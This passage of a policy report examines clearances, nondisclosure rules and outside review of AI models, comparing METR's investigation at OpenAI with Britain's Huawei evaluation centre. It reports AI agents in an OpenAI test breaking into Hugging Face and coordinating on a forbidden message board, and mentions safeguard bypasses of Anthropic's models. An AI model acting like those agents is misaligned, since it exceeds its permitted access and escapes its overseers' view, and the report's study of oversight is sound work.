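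Whether a reviewer of AI models must submit a draft for prepublication review depends on what else the reviewer has seen. Someone who has read compartmented intelligence about a model would probably have to submit a draft about that model, even if it is based on the developer's unclassified evidence. A reviewer whose clearance is for unrelated work on radar would probably have nothing to submit. The agency may remove only classified material, but a six-week wait still matters when developers replace their models every few months.

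### What does bind the reviewer

The developer's main protection is a nondisclosure agreement, which can cover anything the two sides choose, including results that are merely embarrassing. If the reviewer breaks it, the developer can sue for damages, ask a court to stop further disclosure, and refuse the reviewer access in future.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when someone discloses it in breach of a duty to keep it secret. The court can order the person to stop, and it can award damages, which it can triple if the breach was wilful and malicious. The Act covers less than a typical confidentiality contract because it protects only information that others could profit from. A filter's trigger thresholds would probably qualify, but a record that staff skipped a safety test might not, since a rival could do little with it. If the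 record didn't qualify, the company would have to rely on the contract.

The Act also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They aren't liable for the disclosure under any federal or state trade secret law. The protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper or another company's researchers.

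The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes two kinds of trade secret theft a crime. The first carries up to 15 years in prison and requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The second carries up to ten years and requires the thief to intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and to intend or know that this will injure the owner. The second offence would cover a reviewer who sold a training method to a rival. It would be a poor fit for one who gave a newspaper a damning safety report without payment, because it's hard to say who was meant to profit.

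Federal employees must also follow the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the criminal code, which forbids them to disclose company secrets they learn through their work unless a law authorises it. The Act covers a company's processes, operations and style of work as well as its trade secrets in the narrow sense, and it applies even if the employee doesn't intend to profit. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must lose the job. An academic working for an agency on a formal temporary assignment counts as an employee for this purpose, but one who reviews a model under a contract with the developer does not.

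### Company secrets in government files

Agencies can protect company information without classifying it. Under a programme that President Obama created in 2010, they mark it as controlled unclassified information (CUI) when a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection. Proprietary business information is one of the categories. Staff must store and send it carefully, but they can share it with anyone who has a lawful government purpose for it, even someone without a clearance. The programme covers the agency's copy but not the developer's own, unless the developer produced the document for the government.

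A journalist might still request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person. The report's CUI marking doesn't determine whether the exemption applies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily treats it as private and the government has promised to keep it private. Agencies normally tell a company about a request for its records and consider its objections, and the company can sue to stop a release.

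The exemption gives less protection to the government's own findings. When agency staff test a model and write up its score, they produce the score themselves rather than obtain it from the developer. The agency could withhold the parts of the write-up that reveal the company's secrets, but it would need another exemption for the rest, such as the one for classified information. Developers that dislike publicity may therefore have a reason to want officials to classify government findings about their models.

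### One leak by three people

Suppose the developer writes an unclassified report on how well its filters held up in testing. It gives copies to a federal agency, which marks its copy as CUI, and to two academics, who sign the same nondisclosure agreement. One of the academics holds a Secret clearance for unrelated work on radar. The table compares what would happen if a cleared agency employee, the cleared academic or the uncleared academic gave the report to a newspaper, without payment or foreign involvement.

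| Possible consequence | Cleared federal employee | Cleared academic | Uncleared academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of SF-312 | No | No | No, having never signed it |
| Espionage Act charge | Unlikely, though the agency's custody of a copy gives prosecutors an argument | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Trade Secrets Act charge | Yes; up to a year in prison and removal from the job | No | No |
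| Lawsuit for breach of contract | Only if the employee personally signed an agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act | Possible | Yes, for parts that are trade secrets | Yes, for parts that are trade secrets |
| Economic Espionage Act charge | Unlikely without intent to benefit anyone economically | Unlikely, for the same reason | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Effect on clearance | The agency may revoke it | The sponsoring agency may revoke it | None to lose, but the leak could count against a later application |

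The federal employee faces the most serious consequences because of the job, not the clearance, since an uncleared employee of the same agency would face the same charge under the Trade Secrets Act. The two academics owe the developer the same duties and face the same lawsuits. The only difference is that the one with a clearance could lose it.

The cleared academic could lose their clearance under Guideline K of the government's adjudicative guidelines, which officials have used since 2017 to decide who is fit for a clearance. Guideline K covers failures to follow the rules for handling protected information, which expressly includes proprietary information as well as government secrets. Both negligence and deliberate disclosure can count, and leaks to the media are among the examples. Officials weigh it in the person's favour if the failure happened long ago, the training was poor, or the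 person reported a mistake promptly. Guideline E, on personal conduct, also lists the release of proprietary information.

The risk of losing a clearance gives the developer some extra protection against leaks, but how much depends on the person who holds it. A consultant whose income depends on classified contracts could lose a career over a leak, while a professor who uses the clearance twice a year would hardly notice losing it. The developer can complain to the sponsoring agency but can't make it impose a penalty.

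### What a cleared reviewer can do that others can't

The strongest reason to give a security clearance to someone reviewing unclassified evidence is that they can then compare it with classified information. Suppose a developer's report shows that its model fails at most stages of an attack on a water system but is very good at one. An uncleared reviewer would probably find the overall result reassuring, but a cleared reviewer might know from intelligence that a hostile group has mastered every stage except that one. In that case, the model would supply the ability the group lacks.

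Cleared reviewers can also see classified test questions. They might notice that the company's own tests leave out a type of attack the government takes seriously, or that a poor score on the government's test came from a badly set-up tool. Neither the company's uncleared staff nor an agency without the company's records could easily spot these problems.

These gains require more than a clearance. An agency must agree that the reviewer needs the classified material, and the developer must agree to let its documents into a secure room, which they may not leave. The written comparison will often be classified too, so the reviewer may be able to give the company's engineers only general advice.

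A clearance may also reassure a developer wary of outsiders. Government investigators look into a person's finances, foreign ties and criminal record in more depth than most companies could, and Britain relied on cleared staff for its review of Huawei's private code. But the investigation is designed to find out whether someone might betray the country, so it reveals much less about whether they might later take a job with a rival or whether they understand machine learning. Developers can also do their own vetting. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of cybersecurity researchers before giving them more permissive models, though it doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation.

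### Which security risks vetting can reduce

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome. The table gives a judgement of how much each risk could be reduced if reviewers were vetted.

| Risk | What happens | Could vetting reviewers reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains a replica on the model's answers | Partly; it could keep out a rival's or foreign state's agent, but not outside hackers or customers |
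| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Yes, where reviewers see training methods |
| Model manipulation | Someone plants a hidden behaviour or removes safety controls | Yes, where reviewers can change the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Prompts or hidden instructions get past the safeguards | A little; a vetted reviewer is less likely to sell a method, but the public can look for one too |
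| Accidental exposure | A mistake or weak protection reveals sensitive material | No; honest people make mistakes |
| Credential compromise | An intruder steals a reviewer's password or access key | Hardly, unless the reviewer would have handed it over |
| Access persistence | A reviewer's access stays open after the review and an intruder uses it | Hardly; access that expires automatically works better |

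Hurel and colleagues' recommendations fit this pattern. They suggest security screening of staff to guard against model theft, and vetting or clearance-based tiers of access to guard against weaponisation. For accidental exposure, stolen credentials and lingering access, they suggest measures such as training, multifactor authentication and credentials that expire. They rate the ability to change a model's internal workings as the most dangerous kind of access overall, so a developer with limited time for vetting would do well to start with the few reviewers who have that access.

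Incidents at METR in 2026 show that serious security failures can happen without a disloyal insider. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check (METR, 2026). An attacker stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick staff into revealing their login details. Around the same time, a bug in a public web tool left some unpublished data from sensitive models accessible until an outside security researcher reported it.

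METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. Giving every employee a Top Secret clearance would not have prevented either incident. METR responded with measures such as a dedicated security lead, alerts on spending and separate systems for public tools. It had already put information barriers around its most sensitive material, which includes companies' training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Those barriers work much like need-to-know rules but don't require clearances.

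Vetting is more useful when the secret is an idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A company can confine its weights to a few servers, but its training insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and the minds of its staff. The experts consulted for the study thought that spying through human sources was highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. A researcher might reveal an important method in a casual conversation without copying any files.

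A reviewer who reads about a training method likewise remembers it after leaving. SF-312 obliges signers to return classified materials on demand, and a contract can require the same for company documents, but nobody can return what they remember. Choosing trustworthy people therefore matters more for protecting insights than for protecting model weights. But an honest person can still talk carelessly at a conference, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, giving each person only part of the secret, their central principle. They introduce vetting to government standards only at the top two of their five security levels, along with shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel. For most reviews, it would be cheaper to leave out training details that the reviewer doesn't need.

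### Other costs to the reviewer

A clearance also gives the government influence over the person who holds it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have rarely questioned an agency's judgement that someone is unfit for a clearance. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the cybersecurity agency CISA who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. A reviewer who needs a clearance to do the job may hesitate to criticise a government test or a developer the government favours.

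Clearance holders must also report certain foreign contacts and get approval for much of their personal foreign travel, which is awkward in a field whose researchers work across borders. Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance. A developer that required one would therefore exclude many capable reviewers, even from evidence it could lawfully show them under a contract.

### Access by contract: METR's investigation at OpenAI

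Outside researchers have got deep into a developer's files on the strength of an agreement alone. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract, study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the main terms:

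- The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all, after an initial plan for two.
- OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.
- The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 of the messages and files that the agents had exchanged.
- They couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and interview staff.
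- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
- METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

None of these terms depended on a clearance, and a clearance without the agreement would not have given the investigators access to any transcripts. With the agreement, they established that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

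The agreement also restricted the investigators more than SF-312 would have. It let OpenAI remove anything that was not public, whereas a government reviewer looking for secrets may remove only classified information. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase the others. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach, two of the things that someone checking the company's safety commitments would most want to know.

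METR obtained some protection against misleading cuts. Its report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. A reviewer who depends on a developer for the next invitation faces pressure similar to that on a cleared reviewer who depends on an agency.

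### The dismissals at OpenAI

Company confidentiality rules also bind employees who help outside reviewers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

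The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

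Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. The researchers may have revealed something that had nothing to do with safety, or the company may have used its policies to punish inconvenient cooperation with METR. To defend itself in detail, OpenAI might have to reveal more of the information it says it wanted to protect.

The case shows how quickly a company can enforce its own secrecy. OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty without needing a court or a government official. Security clearances would not have protected the researchers' jobs. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would not clearly have helped them either, because it protects confidential reports to government officials and lawyers, and METR is a private organisation. An employee who thinks a developer is breaking the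 law can take evidence to an official under the Act, but has much less protection when giving it to the independent reviewers who may understand it best.

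## Cleared reviewers of private code: the Huawei centre in Britain

Security-cleared staff in Britain have already examined a private company's confidential files on the government's behalf. From November 2010, staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, searched the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for weaknesses that could endanger British networks. They could see the code because they worked for Huawei, while their clearances helped the government decide whom to trust.

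### Who owned the centre and who worked there

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. As other operators began to buy its equipment, the government negotiated safeguards with the company, including the centre. Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre, but the centre's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

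In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called this arrangement "self-policing" and urged the government to staff the centre with GCHQ employees. The committee had assumed that GCHQ already ran the centre, according to its comments in the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013).

Kim Darroch, then the UK's National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre and decided that its staff should remain Huawei employees. His report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), says the main reason was access to the company's code, products and engineers. Huawei had signed nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the suppliers' material to outsiders. To strengthen the government's control, Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead senior appointments and chair a new oversight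 board, with Huawei as deputy chair.

GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sponsored the staff's clearances. Staff generally needed Developed Vetting, the level that members of the intelligence services must hold. Recruits worked under escort until they got it, which typically took six months. The board's reports state this requirement but don't explain why people reading commercial code needed so high a clearance. One likely reason is that vetting gave GCHQ a veto over appointments. Another is that the staff knew about unrepaired weaknesses in national networks.

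The vetting requirement made hiring harder. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and gained eight recruits, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). Recruitment agencies put forward 67 people who did not meet the basic requirements for vetting. Three recruits failed vetting after starting work in 2017, and another did in 2018. The centre still grew from 30 staff in 2016 to 39 at the end of 2019.

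### What the staff could see and who directed them

The staff studied source code, tested equipment and questioned Huawei's engineers. In 2018 they moved to a building that government security teams had approved as secure. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that Huawei's headquarters also approved the building to hold all of the company's source code.

For years, though, the staff received only part of the code, and their clearances did not entitle them to the rest. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that Huawei's delivery team had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished resending the code in 2017, three months ahead of the agreed deadline.

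The NCSC, the operators and the centre planned each year's work together, and one of the NCSC's technical directors approved the plan. This kept any single operator from dominating the programme. The NCSC alone decided which products were relevant to national security, and it wanted the centre to evaluate each one at least every two years.

The centre normally reported a weakness to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant vulnerability so that Britain could deal with the risk first. Huawei employees at the centre withheld these details from their own company at the government's request, and it probably helped that the government had vetted them.

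### How auditors checked the centre's independence

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year from 2014. The government paid for the audits, and the auditors held Developed Vetting clearances too. They examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and whether Huawei cooperated.

The auditors repeatedly found no major concerns but did find lapses. In 2019 Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. It also received three reports on low-impact issues before the NCSC or the operators did. In December 2020 the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff expired before Huawei issued a new one, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

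The audits tested only the centre's independence from Huawei. They did not cover the quality of the testing, the competence of the staff or the merits of the whole arrangement. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, reviewed the technical work, so the agency that directed the centre and chaired its board also judged its competence.

The early audit results also offer limited reassurance. The audits were meant to check whether Huawei supplied the code the centre needed, but the first ones raised no major concerns while the centre was receiving incomplete code. An auditor can confirm that a company responds properly to requests without discovering that its responses are incomplete.

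### What the centre found

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its first three annual reports, the last of which was *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board lowered its assurance in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), which covered work done in 2017. The table gives the results by year of work, so each row comes from the following year's report.

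| Year of work | Product evaluations | Matching inspected code to the product | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Succeeded for one of four pilot products | Limited assurance, for the first time |
| 2018 | 39 | Work on the other pilots unfinished | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Succeeded for eight product builds | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Huawei supplied eight builds that met the requirement | Known faults largely on course for repair; no overall improvement in software quality |

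The matching problem arises because equipment runs a "binary", a file of machine instructions that engineers build from the source code using other programs. To know that they had inspected the right code, the staff had to build a binary from it and show that the result was equivalent to the one in British networks. Huawei's build process made this very difficult. Some of its tools could produce different results from the same code, and leftover files from earlier builds cluttered its systems. The centre matched only one version in 2017, and no operator could use it because it depended on other software that British networks did not have.

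A match would show only that the staff had read the right code, not that the code was good. In 2018 the staff compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to a network. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, from four OpenSSL releases. The newer version had only six copies, but some of its code still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, a few dating back to 2006.

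Huawei also broke its own coding rules. Programmers were supposed to use safe memory-handling functions, but about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions. In some code, unsafe functions had been given safe-sounding names. The board thought developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software, but the board regarded this as a proposed budget for activities the company had not yet specified.

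In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei repaired them but added a command that could switch off other protections. It did better at replacing circuit boards that relied on an outdated operating system. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. The company emphasised this progress in its reply to the 2021 report, quoted in Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*.

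The board used "limited assurance" to mean that it could not be confident of managing the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. The term did not mean that British networks had become more dangerous. The board could give even this much assurance only because the centre had made the defects fairly well understood.

The government later barred Huawei from Britain's 5G rollout but gave mobile operators seven years to stop using its equipment, according to TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues*. The NCSC based its July 2020 advice on new American trade restrictions, which it feared would make some products too hard to assess. The board had no part in that year's policy decisions, so the ban is weak evidence of the centre's influence.

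### Public findings about confidential code

The board published its conclusions even though the reviewers were cleared and the code was confidential. Its members, including Huawei's executives, agreed the reports unanimously. In each report from 2018 to 2021, the board said it had not needed a confidential annex. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden described the board's 2019 report as the most detailed public account of concerns about Huawei's security by any government to that date.

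Board members had to keep information confidential unless its owner agreed in writing to its release, but this rule did not override the board's duty to report. Huawei could object that something was commercially sensitive, and the board would take this into account if it could still report properly on the risks. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. Huawei therefore had less control over publication than OpenAI had over METR's report, because OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public.

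The board gave the number of OpenSSL copies and described types of weakness, but did not explain how to attack a particular network. It discussed the outdated operating system at length without naming the product. A similar report on an AI model could say that a developer's filters failed a certain kind of test without printing the prompts that defeated them.

The government still decided whether to publish the board's reports. The board's terms allowed the board to classify reports according to their contents, and the National Security Adviser decided who received them.

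### What the clearances contributed

The clearances probably contributed little to the technical findings. An uncleared engineer with the same skills and access to the same code could have counted the copies of OpenSSL. The vetting gave the government a say in who joined and some confidence that staff would protect details of unfixed flaws. It also shrank an already small pool of candidates.

The reviewers had access to the code and to Huawei's engineers through their employment and the company's agreement with the government. The government kept the work focused on equipment that mattered to Britain, and the board gave the NCSC regular opportunities to challenge Huawei's answers. During a board visit to Shanghai in 2018, the NCSC chose OpenSSL as a test case and had searches run on Huawei's live development database. The searches found an unmanageable number of permitted OpenSSL versions,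 contrary to the orderly process Huawei had just described.

The effect of public reporting is harder to judge. Parliament and operators without a seat on the board learned from the reports what the centre had found. Huawei repaired more of the known faults after the critical reports, but the NCSC and the operators were also pressing it in private. The board noted in its 2019 report that similar promises, which Huawei first made in 2012, had brought no discernible improvement.

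### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Britain had unusual leverage because Huawei wanted to sell equipment for important national networks and cared about its reputation there. An American AI developer has less to lose by refusing Britain's AI Security Institute. The US government has more influence over such a company because it is a customer and controls exports, but it might be reluctant to weaken a domestic industry it wants to succeed.

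Even with its leverage, Britain found it easier to get access than to get problems fixed. Government experts first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools. Huawei rejected a 2016 report from the centre about the problem, and the centre found the same problem again in 2018. In 2020 a contractual matter also limited which products the NCSC could choose for evaluation, although the board insisted that no contract should restrict that choice.

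The centre also depended on US government decisions. In 2019 the United States placed Huawei's British company, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, which delayed some of the centre's testing tools and equipment. Huawei moved the centre to a separate subsidiary in November 2020 to keep it running. The American order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that British reviewers of AI could face a similar problem.

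Source code also differs from the evidence an AI reviewer needs. Engineers can read it, although GCHQ warned from the outset that nobody could be sure of finding every flaw in more than a million lines. Reading a model's weights reveals far less about what the model will do, so reviewers depend more on testing it. A reviewer can easily check whether two files of weights are identical, but would need access to the developer's servers to confirm which file customers are using. The developer might also have changed the filters or instructions around the model, which affect its behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

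Omissions can also be harder to detect in test records than in source code. Reviewers may notice missing source code when they try to rebuild the product and the result doesn't match, but a developer's transcripts may look complete even if it leaves out those of its worst test. Reviewers would need the testing system's own logs, or staff who could tell them what was missing.

AI reviewers may also need to work faster than the centre, which had about 39 people for one company and aimed to examine each product every two years. Developers may replace an AI model within months, so a recruit who waited six months for a clearance could miss the model they were hired to review.

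The centre's job was to find security flaws, but its work also partly checked whether Huawei kept its safety commitments. The centre compared the code with Huawei's own rules, and the board compared the results with the company's public promises. This worked because violations of coding rules show up in the product. Reviewers could not tell from an AI model alone whether its developer had broken a promise about when staff may use it. They would need access records and internal messages, which a company might guard even more closely than its code.

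## Whether safety evidence should be classified

Britain had security-cleared staff read Huawei's confidential code, and it still published their findings. The US government has told the public much less about the AI models it tests. It classified the benchmark and the threshold, kept the framework private, and told its testing centre to pause its public reports. Hardly anyone argues that agencies should publish working attack instructions, but people disagree about how much else officials should keep secret, such as scores, rules, dates and broken promises.

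### The case for secrecy

Testers who look for dangerous abilities try to draw out a model's most harmful output, so better testing produces more dangerous records. If a team spent three weeks getting a model to write a working attack on hospital equipment, the transcript would contain both the attack and the prompts that got past the filters, and an attacker who obtained it could repeat the work in an afternoon.

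Hostile states have good reason to want AI developers' confidential safety evidence, and nondisclosure agreements do little to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing it. Classification restricts the evidence to guarded networks and vetted readers, with criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. A company can pay for secure servers and background checks itself, so classification adds the most protection where the developer's own security is weak.

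Test questions need protection too, because a developer that knew them could train its model to refuse those questions and little else. But Scale AI protected its chemistry benchmark just by withholding the questions. The need for valid tests is therefore a good argument for keeping questions confidential but a weak one for classifying them.

The hardest argument to answer is that, as with the attack on a water system, only someone with access to intelligence can tell whether a test score matters. A model with a frightening score might add no danger if a hostile group bought better tools years ago, and the company's disclosures wouldn't reveal that. This justifies classifying the government's comparison of a model with a particular threat, but not the score itself or a record showing that the developer broke a promise.

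### The administration's reasons

Officials have said little in public about why they won't publish the framework. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports two defences: national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

Some people in the industry told Mitchell's sources that the guidance was thin because the framework would change with the technology. This explanation has some merit. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a published rule could be out of date before lawyers finished debating it. Companies might also treat an early version of the rule as a promise.

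Agencies often publish rules that they later amend. Keeping an evolving rule secret doesn't prevent confusion, because the companies taking part in the framework still have to work with the changing text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only those companies would get the details, so the confusion would fall mostly on companies, researchers and allied governments outside the process.

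The pause on the testing centre's reports came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gizmodo. That concern is a reason to check reports for dangerous detail before publishing them, but it is a weaker reason for reports on Chinese open models, because attackers can download the weights and look for the same weaknesses. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify blocking the centre's assessments. His letter quoted a preliminary American and British finding that the guardrails of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Publishing that finding gives businesses information they can act on while giving attackers almost no help.

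### Bringing undisclosed models into the classified process

Some supporters of the classified process think it covers too little. *Under the Radar*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, points out that companies use their best models internally before anyone outside hears of them. In early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Executive Order 14409 sets up government access before a model's release to trusted partners, so a company could use a powerful model for months without the government testing it. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model.

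The institute worries most about theft and misuse by insiders. If a foreign state stole an undisclosed model, it might gain better cyber abilities than the American agencies defending against it, and those agencies would not know what to prepare for. The institute offers three options:

- The agencies could read the existing voluntary framework as covering undisclosed models.
- The President could require leading companies to give agencies access to such models.
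- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, either voluntarily or because the President required it. The reports could include test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and known vulnerabilities.

Under any of the options, a model would qualify once it matched or beat the company's best existing model on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. A company therefore couldn't avoid review by saying it didn't intend to release a particular version.

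Covering internal models is probably the most useful extension of the classified process, because the public would lose very little. Outsiders know almost nothing about these models now, so a secret report to the government would be better than none. It would give officials some information about internal use, which is among the hardest evidence for an outside reviewer to get.

But the proposal has practical problems. A company can't know that its model has crossed a threshold on a benchmark it can't see, so the agencies would have to test models frequently or share the benchmark with cleared company staff. The institute also doesn't identify a law that would let the President require access. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order can't impose new duties on companies without a power granted by Congress.

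The reports also would not show whether a company kept its commitments. A monthly score could show the NSA how capable an internal model was, but not whether staff were using it under the monitoring the company had promised. The agencies would also have to ask for access logs and approval records, which the institute's list does not mention.

### The case against secrecy

When officials decide in private, outsiders can't catch their mistakes. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the June export controls on Anthropic to a report from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter.

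Rasser objects that no public record shows any independent expert checking the findings before officials acted on them, but doesn't claim that the government was wrong about the danger. Without such a check, an error in Amazon's demonstration could have gone unnoticed, and so could a sound warning that Anthropic played down. The episode is evidence against closed decisions in general more than against classification, since secrecy does the same harm whether or not the evidence is classified.

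Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the group's lawsuit over the framework, describes a more open response for comparison. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR published its own investigation the same day. Within about six weeks of the incident, other developers could read why OpenAI's safeguards had failed and check their own. But evaluators and developers can't know whether the government's pre-release review tests for the same failure, so they may repeat the government's work or miss something it already knows.

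The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI controlled what METR could publish. Still, the two reports undermine the idea that a serious AI incident is too dangerous to describe in public. Readers learned how many agents took part, how they communicated and what went wrong with the safeguards.

### Decisions that developers can't predict or contest

A developer needs to know early whether a model will face review, because customers may be waiting for it and investors may be asking for a release date. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". What counts as state-of-the-art could change each time a rival releases a model. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under President George W. Bush, told the Daily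 Signal that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

Small companies are in a worse position than large ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained unknown to much of the industry. A start-up might have four months of money left when it finishes training a model. Not knowing whether the government will ask for 30 of those days could matter more to it than to Google, which reviewed the framework in draft.

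De Mooy argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. If an agency says only that a model crossed a secret threshold, the developer can't show that the testers set up a tool badly or compared the wrong version. An employee with a security clearance might be able to raise such objections in a secure room, but only if the agency agreed to share the results.

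### Favouritism

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the voluntary framework works as a secret licence. On 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release. OpenAI may have agreed to the limit freely, but it had just seen a competitor placed under controls.

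Conner worries that the administration could use such power to reward friends. It might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the President's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and Conner presents no evidence that either has happened. Conner accepts that the government may have had legitimate reasons to restrict Anthropic's Mythos model.

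That concession strengthens the argument, because the problem doesn't depend on bad faith. If the criteria and reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell a fair decision from a corrupt one. Neither an honest official nor a company that lost out can prove whether two companies were treated alike. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that were given early access to advanced models under unpublished criteria.

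Officials could fairly withhold the names of trusted partners, at least for a while, because a list would show foreign spies who holds the most capable models. That reason doesn't justify withholding the selection criteria, which would help honest applicants far more than spies.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September 2026. It said it was not seeking classified information and left the benchmark and threshold out of its request. It asked for the unclassified parts of the system: the framework's text, the terms of participation, the trusted partners and the legal authority. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to specific records.

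The government refused all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, which withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
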